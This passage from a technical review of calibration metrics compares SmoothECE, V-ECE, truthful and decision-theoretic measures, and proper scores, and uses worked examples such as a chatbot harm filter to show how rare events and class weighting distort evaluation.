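*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* shows more generally that if a model's probabilities cover some range around a value c, then for any method and any sample size, there are outcome patterns for which the average estimate of squared calibration error is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. An analyst has to either rule out such patterns by assuming that the event is about equally frequent at neighbouring stated probabilities, or measure something other than the true calibration error.

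### Smoothing instead of binning

With bins, a case just inside a boundary counts fully and a case just outside doesn't count at all. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace this cut-off with a gradual one. At each point t between 0 and 1, their measure, SmoothECE, takes the difference between outcome and stated probability for every case and weights it by a bell curve centred on t, so that the nearest cases count most. It then adds up the absolute values of these weighted averages over all t:

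SmoothECE at bandwidth σ = ∫ |(1/n) Σ_i K_σ(t, f_i)(y_i − f_i)| dt.

Here f_i is the stated probability, y_i is the outcome, and K_σ is the bell curve, reflected at 0 and 1 so that none of its weight falls outside that range. Its width, the bandwidth σ, plays the same role as bin width. A wide curve lets opposite errors cancel, and a narrow one picks up chance variation.

Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that widening the curve never increases the error. Exactly one bandwidth therefore equals the error it produces, and they use that one. If a bandwidth of 0.02 gives an error of 0.08 and a bandwidth of 0.10 gives 0.04, the bandwidth they use lies between 0.04 and 0.08, and a computer can find it quickly by repeatedly halving that range.

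SmoothECE is designed to track the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change in the stated probabilities that would make the model perfectly calibrated. Unlike the true calibration error, this distance cannot jump when the predictions change very slightly. SmoothECE is always at least half the distance and at most twice the square root of the distance. These limits are loose, so a SmoothECE of 5% can correspond to a distance anywhere from 0.06 to 10 percentage points.

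Analysts have nothing to tune if they follow the rule for choosing the bandwidth, but they don't always follow it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the bandwidth of its smoothed reliability diagrams at 0.05, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses 0.1. Błasiok and Nakkiran accept that forecasts with only a few distinct values, such as Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%, need no smoothing.

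Smoothing ECE may make little difference for ordinary classifiers. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram et al. (2024) compared binned ECE with their own smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two gave similar values.

### Adding up the differences

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, object that a free choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident. They consider this especially troubling where regulators want one standard for everybody. They instead sort the cases by stated probability and keep a running total of outcome minus stated probability, divided by the number of cases. The total stays near zero for a calibrated model. It falls where the stated probabilities are too high, and a steeper fall means a larger gap.

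They summarise the graph by its largest distance from zero or by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest points. The range equals the largest total error over any unbroken stretch of stated probabilities. In the five-bin example used to introduce ECE, the running total at the bin boundaries has a range of 5.25%, the combined contribution of the four overconfident bins, compared with an ECE of 5.75%.

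This measure has no bandwidth or number of bins to set, and it is less noisy than ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model with n cases, the range averages about 1.6 × s/√n, where s is again the typical standard deviation of an outcome. With 1,000 cases and s = 0.3, the range would average 1.5%, while ECE with 15 equal-mass bins would average 2.9%.

However, the range is close to the average gap only if the errors stay in the same direction over long stretches. Suppose a model's probabilities are five points too high in the lowest tenth of cases, five points too low in the next tenth, and so on. The average gap is 5%, but the range is only 0.5%, because the errors in neighboring tenths cancel out.

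### Multiplying neighbours

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* estimates the squared calibration error from pairs of cases. Imagine two cases with the same stated probability, where the true frequency is higher by g. Each outcome exceeds the stated probability by g on average. Squaring one of these differences would add the variance of the outcome, but multiplying the two together does not, because chance affects them independently. The product therefore averages g². Since two cases rarely have exactly the same stated probability, the method sorts the cases and multiplies each difference by the next one in order:

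(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f_i)(y_{i+1} − f_{i+1}).

On average, the result is never above the true squared error and falls below it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls across the range of probabilities. If the gap climbs from zero to ten points and returns to zero, V is 0.2, and the shortfall with 1,000 cases is at most 0.0012. Instead of using bins, the method assumes that V is not enormous. This assumption fails when outcomes are fixed and follow no pattern from one stated probability to the next.

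Pooling only two cases at a time makes the estimate noisy. For a calibrated model, its standard deviation is about s²/√n, or 0.0028 for 1,000 cases when s is 0.3. A gap of five percentage points everywhere gives a squared error of 0.0025, so it would be hard to detect in a test set of that size.

### Predicting the sign of the gap

To estimate an average absolute gap, it is enough to know its direction in each region. If the event is more frequent than stated for some group of cases, the average of outcome minus stated probability over new cases from that group is an unbiased estimate of the gap. If it is less frequent, the analyst reverses the subtraction. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, turn this into a procedure:

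1. Split the test set into five parts.
2. Use four of them to fit a recalibration function, which converts each stated probability into an estimate of the true frequency.
3. For each case in the fifth part, check whether the function raises or lowers the stated probability. If it raises it, record y − f. If it lowers it, record f − y.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the recorded numbers.

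If the function gets every direction right, the expected estimate equals the true calibration error, even if the function gets the sizes badly wrong. Where it gets the direction wrong, the gap counts as negative, so the estimate falls by twice the gap. The estimate is therefore never too high on average. Mistakes about direction are most likely where the gap is small, where they have little effect on the estimate.

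The analyst chooses a recalibration function instead of bins. Berta and colleagues use decision trees that start from temperature scaling and correct the miscalibration that remains. No function can raise the expected estimate above the true calibration error, so a function that gives higher estimates across many datasets is better. There is no such test for the number of bins in ECE. An analyst who tried many functions on one dataset and reported the highest estimate would reintroduce an upward bias.

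They tested V-ECE on 176 classifiers for yes-or-no events. They kept each classifier's real predictions but drew new outcomes from a fitted model, so they knew the true error, which had a median of 1.2%. V-ECE was among the most accurate of 16 estimators of the average absolute gap, but it was statistically tied with plain ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. They differed more clearly in how often they overestimated the gap. Versions of V-ECE were too high in 13% to 34% of trials, while most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases were too high in 69% to 98%. Those estimators were still better at ranking the eight models for each dataset. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five methods, although it typically recovered only about 72% of the true gap.

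The methods can disagree widely even when chance plays no part. For Nixon and colleagues' artificial classifier, which was wrong in all 450 predictions at confidence 0.52 and right in all 550 at 0.58, the results would be:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.3% |
| SmoothECE | about 10% |
| Range of the running total | 23.4% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 46.5% |
| V-ECE, with both directions right | 46.5% |
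| Neighbour products (square root) | 46.7% |

If the classifier always behaves like this, the true calibration error is 46.5%. SmoothECE is much lower because changing every confidence to 0.55, an average change of only three points, would make the classifier calibrated. The running total falls by 23.4 points over the wrong answers and then climbs back over the right ones, so its range is only about half the true error. Choosing among these measures after seeing the results gives an evaluator nearly as much freedom as choosing the bins.

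### When honesty raises the measured error

A forecaster can lower her ECE by misstating later forecasts to offset earlier mistakes, as the section on ECE showed. On a finite test set, even a forecaster with no mistakes to offset may get a lower calibration error by misstating the true probabilities. Suppose two independent events have true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and ECE is computed with a separate bin for each stated probability. An honest forecaster has one event in each bin, and the gap in each is 0.4 or 0.6 depending on whether the event happens, with an average of 0.48. If another forecaster says 0.5 both times, both events fall in one bin, where the gap is zero if exactly one of them happens and 0.5 otherwise, with an average of 0.24.

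| Stated probabilities | Expected ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Researchers call a measure truthful if stating the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected error. The Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a calibration measure, since it doesn't approach zero for a calibrated forecaster as the test set grows.

More data does not necessarily fix the problem. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine events whose true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster, who reports these probabilities, never repeats a number, so their unbinned ECE is at least 1/3 however many events there are. The ECE of someone who always says 0.5 shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. Even a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who always says 0.501 gets a lower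 ECE than the honest one. They also prove that, for the previously known calibration measures, replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never raises the measured error on any dataset.

Their solution depends on how chance enters the calculation. Let r be the stated probabilities, p the true ones and y the outcomes. For any group of independent cases, the expected square of the total difference is

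E[(Σ(r − y))²] = (Σ(r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

The last term is due to chance, and the forecaster can't affect it. But the usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's square by the number of cases in the bin. The total contribution of chance then grows with the number of bins that contain forecasts, so a forecaster can reduce it by using fewer different probabilities. Hartline and colleagues remove this incentive by dividing every square by the same number, T², where T is the number of cases in the test set.

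Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, cuts the range from 0 to 1 in two, squares the total difference on each side, adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages the result over all possible cuts. It is exactly truthful, and for a calibrated forecaster it shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. In the two-event example, both forecasters have an expected error of 0.12, because 0.5 is also a calibrated forecast for that pair. If the events are instead drawn at random from a population in which half have each probability, the honest forecaster has the lower expected error, 0.12 against 0.125.

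The measure's scale is less convenient. Ignoring chance variation, a model whose probabilities are all ten points too high scores between 0.005 and 0.01, depending on how the probabilities are spread. Hartline and colleagues show that small changes can also make a squared calibration error with equal-mass bins truthful, since every bin holds the same number of cases whatever probabilities the forecaster reports.

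*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a truthful measure for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when an evaluator applies it to confidence in a chosen answer, and supplies a version that is truthful. The original measure fails because the forecaster's report also determines which answer the evaluator checks. Suppose three answers have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a single question, an honest report has an expected squared error of 0.25 on its top answer. A forecaster who reports 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 makes the least likely answer the top one and lowers the expected squared error to 0.20, because it is easier to predict that an unlikely answer will be wrong.

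### Measures that protect decisions

Forecasts can be very close to calibrated and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose all 500 events given a probability of 0.499 happen, and none of the 500 given 0.501 do. SmoothECE is about 2%, because changing every forecast by 0.001 would make them calibrated. But someone who acts whenever the stated probability exceeds 0.5 is wrong all 1,000 times, and would have been right half the time by ignoring the forecasts.

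Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, call a measure decision-theoretic if it gives an upper limit on how much anyone can lose by acting on the forecasts instead of on the base rate. Such a measure must be large in this example but close to zero for someone who forecasts 0.5 for a series of fair coin flips. It therefore has to jump when the forecasts move by 0.001, and a forecaster can exploit the jump.

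Qiao and Zhao proved that when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast, no measure can be truthful while also giving low error to 50% forecasts of fair coins and protecting every decision-maker. If a measure has the other two properties, then on some sequences of T events an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to T, while a strategic forecaster's grows no faster than √T.

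They also found a way to reduce the conflict. Their step calibration error protects decision-makers. It is the largest distance from zero of Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' running total, before dividing by the number of cases. Averaging it over random subsets of the events makes it approximately truthful if the true probabilities contain some random variation, so that they cannot all exactly equal someone's decision threshold. If the events are independent, an honest forecaster's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The impossibility result is therefore a bigger concern for forecasters who adapt to earlier outcomes than for a fixed classifier on a test set of unrelated cases.

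### Whether to measure calibration alone

Some researchers think the search for a better calibration measure is mostly misdirected. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that developers should use a proper score to decide which model is better, and use calibration measures only to check whether a model needs recalibrating. Calibration error and error rate can't settle the choice when each favors a different model, but a proper score can, because it reflects the losses from decisions based on the probabilities, averaged over many possible thresholds.

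In one of their tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a recalibrated ResNet-20 had a log score of 0.101, as a fraction of the score for always stating the base rates. Another network, RepVGG-A2, scored 0.092 without recalibration. Lower is better, so RepVGG-A2 gave better probabilities overall, even though about 20% of its score was due to miscalibration.

Ferrer and Ramos recommend diagnosing miscalibration by fitting a recalibration function on separate data and reporting how much it improves the proper score, an amount they call the calibration loss. In one test, a system judged whether pairs of voice recordings came from the same speaker, and about 2% of the 114,072 pairs belonged to the rarer class. Its log score was nearly twice as bad as the score from stating the base rate every time, and recalibration reduced it by 99.6%. But the system's ECE was 8.6%, or 1.8% in the top-answer version.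 An error of 8.6 points is large beside a base rate of 2%, but a reader can't see that from the ECE alone.

In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner (2022) argue that a recalibration method leaves resolution unchanged if it never merges two different predictions, as temperature scaling doesn't. Any change in the Brier score is then a change in calibration, which the analyst can measure without bins. The usual calibration measures give inaccurate estimates of the same improvement, and the inaccuracy grows as the test set shrinks. Gruber and Buettner also prove that with ten classes, a model can have zero error by the top-answer and class-by-class measures while the root-mean-square error of its full list of probabilities is at least 0.94.

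Nixon and colleagues instead want a single number that measures only calibration. They point out that developers already train models on proper scores, and the models often come out miscalibrated. Gruber and Buettner concede that the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. The case for such a number is strongest for an operator with a threshold, who needs to know whether requests scored at 0.1 are harmful 10% of the time. The Brier score can't answer that question, since classifiers A and B in the first section had identical Brier scores even though A was calibrated and B's probabilities were badly wrong. Gruber and Buettner's method can't answer it either, because it shows how much recalibration helped, not how much error is left.

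Defenders of proper scores have a good reply to the point about training. A network can reach an excellent log score on its training cases by becoming overconfident, but the overconfidence will show in its log score on new cases, so the miscalibration is evidence of overfitting rather than of a fault in the score. They reply to the operator that calibration loss isolates the same component and expresses it as an achievable improvement. Ferrer and Ramos go further, saying that reporting a system's calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. That seems too strong, since an operator who can't alter a model can still move the threshold or send more cases to human reviewers.

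Both camps accept that a proper score has calibration and resolution parts, so much of the dispute is about which number to publish. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) proposes plotting calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the predictions are. It criticizes SmoothECE diagrams for leaving out sharpness, which made it hard to compare two recalibration methods that traded off calibration and sharpness.

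Taking the calibration part from a proper score still requires assumptions. In one of Ferrer and Ramos's simulations, the model used the wrong base rates. Calibration loss computed with temperature scaling missed most of this error, because a single temperature cannot correct base rates. A more flexible function detected it. V-ECE also depends on a fitted recalibration function, although it needs only the direction of each correction.

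## Rare outcomes, and why they cannot be scored on their own (2012 to 2026)

If 1% of the requests to a chatbot are harmful, a filter that gives every request a 0% probability of being harmful has a Brier score of 0.01. A filter that gives every request the base rate of 1% scores 0.0099, and one that gives harmful requests 100% and harmless requests 0% scores 0. Every filter that improves on the base rate therefore scores between 0 and 0.0099. For an event that happens half the time, that range is 0 to 0.25. Prati and Johari (2026) compare these two ranges in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* and warn that a rare outcome can have a much lower Brier score than a common one even if the forecasts for both are equally miscalibrated. The biased osteoporosis forecasts in Hoessly's simulation looked good for the same reason.

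Understated risk also adds little to the ECE when harmful requests are rare. A stated probability cannot go below 0, so in a bin where 1% of requests are harmful, it can be at most one percentage point too low. Averaged over all the bins, understated risk can add no more than the base rate to the ECE. The filter that always gives a probability of 0 has an ECE of 1%, which would look excellent in most tables of results. Overstated risk has no such limit, so if the base rate is 1% and the ECE is 5%, at least four of the five points come from probabilities that are too high. The version of ECE that uses confidence is no better here, because a filter that labels every request harmless with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero.

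### A fivefold error with an ECE of zero

When events are rare, most stated probabilities are small, and with ten equal-width bins nearly every case falls in the lowest one, from 0 to 0.1. Suppose a filter uses only two probabilities for 10,000 requests:

| Stated probability | Requests | Harmful requests expected | Harmful requests found | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 9 | 45 | 0.005 |
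| 0.091 | 1,000 | 91 | 55 | 0.055 |

Both groups fall in the lowest bin, where the mean stated probability and the observed frequency are both 1%. The ECE is exactly zero, although the filter understates the risk of 9,000 requests fivefold. Ten equal-mass bins would separate the two groups, but the ECE would still be only 0.72% if the harmful requests were spread evenly.

The error matters to an operator with a low threshold. Suppose a miss is 499 times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the best threshold 0.2%. The actual risk in both groups is higher than that, so the operator should have a person check all 10,000 requests. If the operator relies on the stated probabilities, it checks only 1,000 and misses 45 of the 100 harmful requests. Counting each false alarm as 1, the total loss is 23,400, compared with 9,900 for checking everything.

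The Brier and log scores both detect the miscalibration, but to different degrees:

| Probabilities | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| As issued: 0.001 and 0.091 | 0.00982 | 0.0542 |
| Recalibrated: 0.005 and 0.055 | 0.00968 | 0.0496 |
| 0.01 for every request | 0.00990 | 0.0560 |

Recalibration improves the Brier score by 1.5% and the log score by 8%. Which error counts more also depends on the score. About 90% of the Brier score's reliability term comes from the 1,000 requests whose stated probability is 3.6 points too high, and 10% from the 9,000 where it is 0.4 points too low. For the log score, about 80% comes from the 9,000, because it penalises an error of a given size more heavily near 0.

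The differences look less trivial when compared with the base-rate forecast. The filter achieves only 36% of the improvement over the base rate that it would achieve after recalibration on the Brier score, and only 29% on the log score. An even simpler check is to space the bin boundaries by factors of ten and compare the expected number of events in each bin with the actual number. Here, 9 events were expected and 45 were found, so the filter is clearly miscalibrated.

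### Scoring events and non-events separately

Since harmless requests dominate the average, an evaluator may want to score the harmful ones separately. Write B₁ for the mean squared error over the cases where the event happened, and B₀ for the mean squared error over the rest. If π is the base rate,

Brier score = πB₁ + (1 − π)B₀.

With a base rate of 1%, B₁ has a hundredth of the weight. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, proposed reporting the two parts separately, as a stratified Brier score. They found that models trained on data with few events systematically underestimated the probability for cases from the rarer class, even when overall calibration seemed good.

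Their conclusion may be right about those models, but a poor B₁ is not enough to establish it. Here are the two parts for the filter above, before and after recalibration, and for two forecasters who ignore the requests altogether:

| Probabilities | Brier score | B₁ (harmful) | B₀ (harmless) | Average of B₁ and B₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued: 0.001 and 0.091 | 0.0098 | 0.904 | 0.0008 | 0.452 |
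| Recalibrated: 0.005 and 0.055 | 0.0097 | 0.937 | 0.0003 | 0.468 |
| 0.5 for every request | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 for every request | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Recalibration makes B₁ worse. It raises the predicted probability for 45 of the 100 harmful requests from 0.001 to 0.005 but lowers it for the other 55 from 0.091 to 0.055, so the average falls from about 5% to about 3%. The recalibrated filter matches the frequencies exactly, but it gives every harmful request a probability below 6%.

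Any calibrated forecaster who cannot separate the cases well will do something similar. Among the cases with stated probability q, a share q turn out to be events, so cases with a high q supply more of the events. The average probability stated for the events is therefore the mean of q² divided by the mean of q. For a calibrated forecaster, the mean of q is π and the variance of q is the resolution, so

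average probability stated for the events = π + resolution / π.

The recalibrated filter's average probability on harmful requests is 0.01 + 0.000225/0.01, or 3.25%. This average reaches 100% only if the resolution equals its maximum, π(1 − π), which requires perfect separation of harmful and harmless requests. To average 50% on the harmful requests, a calibrated filter would need about 22 times this filter's resolution. If most harmful requests look much like harmless ones, a calibrated filter has to give most of them low probabilities.

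An evaluator can show that a model understates the risk only by finding a group of cases that the model treats alike, or that share some feature known in advance, in which the event happens more often than the model predicts. In the example, the 9,000 requests at 0.001 form such a group, but the 100 harmful requests do not, because nobody could have picked them out beforehand.

As a remedy, Wallace and Dahabreh proposed averaging many estimators, each calibrated on a random sample in which the two classes are balanced. They report that this greatly improved performance on the rarer class without much effect on overall calibration. That improvement is weak evidence by itself, since raising every probability always improves B₁. The overall calibration result matters more, although an overall figure can hide a fivefold error.

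Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models*, found that models built from decision trees can overestimate how common the rarer class is. The estimate depends systematically on hyperparameters, the settings the developer chooses before training. A developer who raises such a model's rare-event probabilities, assuming they are too low, could make the model worse.

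### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. An earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people in 2009, and prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's reduced two-year sentence. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a general problem. If people grade forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

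For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is p, the forecaster states q, and an examiner applies the squared error only if the disaster happens. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − q)².

This falls steadily as q rises and reaches zero at q = 1, whatever p is. A forecaster who believes the risk is one in a million still does best by predicting disaster with certainty. In the table above, the forecaster who always says 1 has a perfect B₁ but a full Brier score of 0.99.

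Lerch and colleagues show that the problem also affects forecasts of quantities. They simulated an outcome as the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of its variance, and random noise. One forecaster knows the predictable part, and another knows only the long-run distribution. The third forecaster, the extremist, knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The score in the table adds up the Brier score for "the outcome is at most z" over every value z, and lower is better.

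| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Knows only the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. The log score gives the same reversal. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcome more predictable, the honest forecaster scored best on the extreme outcomes too, so for quantities the dilemma arises mainly where prediction is difficult. For yes-or-no events, better predictability does not remove the dilemma, because the best possible score on the disasters is zero, and a forecaster can get it only by stating 100% before every one of them.

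Grouping cases by the stated probability, as in a reliability diagram, avoids the problem, because a calibrated forecaster's probabilities match the frequencies in every group. Grouping by input features known before the outcome is also safe for proper scores, because the true probability is still the best forecast for every case in the group.

B₁ still has some value as a description. Prati and Johari show that for forecasts of only 0 or 1, B₁ equals one minus recall, and B₀ equals the false-alarm rate. Evaluators report false alarms alongside recall because a filter can reach 100% recall by blocking everything, and B₁ should be reported with B₀ for the same reason. Evaluators can use a test set made up entirely of attacks to measure a filter's recall at a fixed threshold, but not to check whether the filter's probabilities are right.

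### What class weights reward

As a compromise, an evaluator might grade every case but give more weight to the events. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, discuss a version of this idea that Gerds and colleagues proposed in 2008 for medical risk models. The squared error counts w₁ times if the event happens and w₀ times if it does not. For a true probability p and a stated probability q, the expected score is

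w₁p(1 − q)² + w₀(1 − p)q².

Its derivative with respect to q is −2w₁p(1 − q) + 2w₀(1 − p)q. Setting this to zero gives the forecast with the best expected score:

q = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

This equals p only if the two weights are equal, or if p is 0 or 1. Otherwise the evaluator is rewarding a false statement. Evaluators commonly weight each class by the inverse of its share of the cases, so that rare and common classes count equally. With a base rate of 1%, w₁ is 1/0.01 and w₀ is 1/0.99, so an event counts 99 times as much as a non-event. The best forecasts are then:

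| True probability | Forecast with the best expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 92% |

If a squared-error score counts each event 99 times and each non-event once, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by saying 50%. This weighting is equivalent to grading forecasts in a world where the odds of an event are 99 times as high, so the score rewards the probabilities that would be true there. Using another proper score in place of the squared error would not help. Lerch and colleagues describe Gneiting and Ranjan's 2011 proof that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

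The distortion can change which model scores best. The average of B₁ and B₀ in the earlier table is a class-weighted Brier score with inverse-prevalence weights. The miscalibrated filter scores better on it than the recalibrated one, and always forecasting 0.5, which requires no information about the requests, scores better than both.

Training on artificially balanced data has the same effect as these weights. If a developer keeps every harmful request and discards all but one in 99 of the harmless ones, half of the requests whose real risk is 1% will be harmful in the training data. Prati and Johari cite experiments by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who found that discarding majority cases in this way systematically distorts the probabilities. A developer can undo the distortion by solving the formula for p:

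p = w₀q / (w₀q + w₁(1 − q)).

Class weights can therefore be reasonable in training, if the developer converts the probabilities back and checks them on ordinary data. They are much harder to defend in an evaluation, because they give better scores to developers who skip the conversion.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

An operator who fears rare disasters still has good reason to want some errors to count more than others. Mistaking a 0.1% risk for a 0.5% risk may change what the operator does, even if mistaking 60% for 70% would not. To account for this, Zhu and colleagues weight the thresholds at which people act instead of weighting the outcomes.

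Their method starts from a different way of reading the Brier score. Take an operator with threshold c, who loses c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, so that c is the best threshold. If the event happens after a forecast of q, every operator with a threshold above q has missed it. Averaging the loss over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives

∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2.

If the event does not happen, every operator with a threshold below q has raised a false alarm, and the average loss is

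∫ from 0 to q of c dc = q²/2.

These are half the usual squared errors, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over a hypothetical population of operators whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of these operators think a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 1% have a threshold below 1%. This makes them a poor match for the operators of a filter for catastrophic requests.

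Zhu and colleagues replace the even spread with a weight w(c) that reflects the thresholds people would really use. The expected score for a true probability p is then

p ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c)w(c) dc + (1 − p) ∫ from 0 to q of c w(c) dc,

and its derivative with respect to q is w(q)(q − p). Wherever the weight is positive, the expected score falls as q approaches p from either side, so honesty remains the best policy. Class weights fail because they multiply the penalties for misses and false alarms by different amounts, which moves the minimum. A threshold weight multiplies both by the same amount at each value of q. If w is zero over some range, the score is still proper but not strictly proper, because it cannot distinguish forecasts within that range. The log score belongs to the same family, with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is why it gave so much importance to the 9,000 requests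 with low scores.

For the filter in the example, suppose the relevant thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The filter scores 0.00455 as issued and 0.00383 after recalibration, a 16% improvement. All of the improvement comes from the 9,000 requests whose risk the filter had understated. Lowering the 0.091 forecasts to 0.055 doesn't change the score, because an operator with a threshold below 1% would check those requests either way. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.00495, the same as always forecasting the base rate and worse than both versions of the filter.

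Zhu and colleagues tested their score on a million simulated patients, half of whom had a disease. They took a model that predicted every patient's true risk and made two miscalibrated copies. One overestimated risks above 50%, so 80% became about 92%, and the other underestimated risks below 50%, so 20% became about 8%. They halved the usual Brier score, as in the derivation above, and chose a weight concentrated on low thresholds, peaking at 20%.

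| Model | Unweighted score | Score weighted towards low thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.0996 | 0.1068 |
| High risks exaggerated | 0.1068 | 0.1077 |
| Low risks understated | 0.1068 | 0.1227 |

The unweighted score cannot distinguish the two bad models, because their errors mirror each other. The weighted score shows that exaggerating high risks does almost no harm to people who act at low thresholds, while understating low risks does a lot. The simulated disease was not rare, so the simulation demonstrates the principle but does not show how well the score works for rare events.

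Zhu and colleagues also used data on 3,384 biopsies from men under surveillance for prostate cancer, 23% of which found high-grade cancer. They assumed that missing such a cancer was typically seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which puts the risk threshold for a biopsy at one in eight. They trained one model on the real results and another on deliberately corrupted results, but gave the second an extra simulated predictor. The second model separated patients slightly better (AUC 0.78 against 0.76) but overstated their risk. The first model had a slightly better ordinary Brier score, though the difference could have been due to chance, and did clearly better on two scores weighted towards low thresholds.

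Someone has to choose the weights, preferably before seeing the results. One procedure Zhu and colleagues suggest is to show physicians a set of patients with estimated risks, ask which ones they would treat, and infer the spread of thresholds from the answers. They argue that the exact weights need not matter much, and their two low-threshold scores ranked the models in the same order. The weights may matter more for very rare disasters, where one operator might act at a risk of one in a thousand and another at one in a million.

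A similar solution works for forecasts of quantities, with weights on the levels that count as extreme. In the simulation with the extremist, Lerch and colleagues kept every case but added up the Brier score only over levels above 1.64, which 5% of outcomes exceed. The honest forecaster scored 0.018, the one who knew only the long-run distribution 0.019, and the extremist 0.575. The forecasters now rank in the right order because the score also penalises forecasts of extreme outcomes that do not occur.

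But emphasising extremes does not necessarily make it easier to find the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that was slightly wrong about extremes, using samples with about five outcomes in the extreme region. Tests based on the weighted scores had no clear advantage over a test based on the ordinary log score. They explain this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of the probabilities they give to all the data. The ordinary log score is closely related to that ratio, while a weighted score ignores part of the data. This argument is strongest when one of the two forecasts is correct. If both are wrong in different places, as with the two bad disease models, more data will not settle which error is worse, so whoever chooses the weights has to make that judgement.

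### Scores that do not depend on the base rate

Threshold weights do not remove the influence of the base rate, and some researchers want a score that does not change when events become rarer. Prati and Johari consider measures that depend only on the base rate, B₁, and B₀. They show that when the numbers of events and non-events change but the spread of forecasts within each class stays the same, such a measure is unaffected only if it can be calculated from B₁ and B₀ alone. A class-weighted Brier score meets this condition only with inverse-prevalence weights, possibly multiplied by constants, and Prati and Johari point out that these weights generally make the score improper.

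The score k₁B₁ + k₀B₀, with fixed constants k₁ and k₀, rewards honest forecasts at only one base rate. It is a class-weighted score with w₁ = k₁/π and w₀ = k₀/(1 − π). By the formula for the best forecast under class weights, it rewards honesty only if w₁ = w₀. If k₁ and k₀ are equal, the base rate must be 50%.

Calibration depends on the base rate, so any measure of calibration does too. Of the 1,000 requests that the recalibrated filter scores at 0.055, 55 are harmful and 945 are harmless. If an evaluator builds a test set by discarding nine tenths of the harmless requests, about 37% of the remaining requests scored at 0.055 will be harmful. The filter will be badly miscalibrated on that test set, even though its scores haven't changed. Prati and Johari prove that a model can stay calibrated after a change in base rate only if it never assigns the same probability to an event and a non-event.

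Even so, they recommend B₁ and B₀, or their sum, for practitioners who need a summary that doesn't depend on the base rate. The pair is useful for describing how a model treats each class. The sum is riskier, because people will use a single number to choose between models, and with this one they would choose the forecaster who says 0.5 every time.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues more directly for ignoring the base rate. Nikolopoulos observes that common measures of alarm systems, including accuracy, favour extreme thresholds as events become rarer, until the best policy is never to raise an alarm or always to raise one. The proposed alternatives depend only on the share of events caught and the share of non-events that trigger a false alarm. In simulations with base rates from 1% down to one in a million, they gave stable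 thresholds and consistent model rankings.

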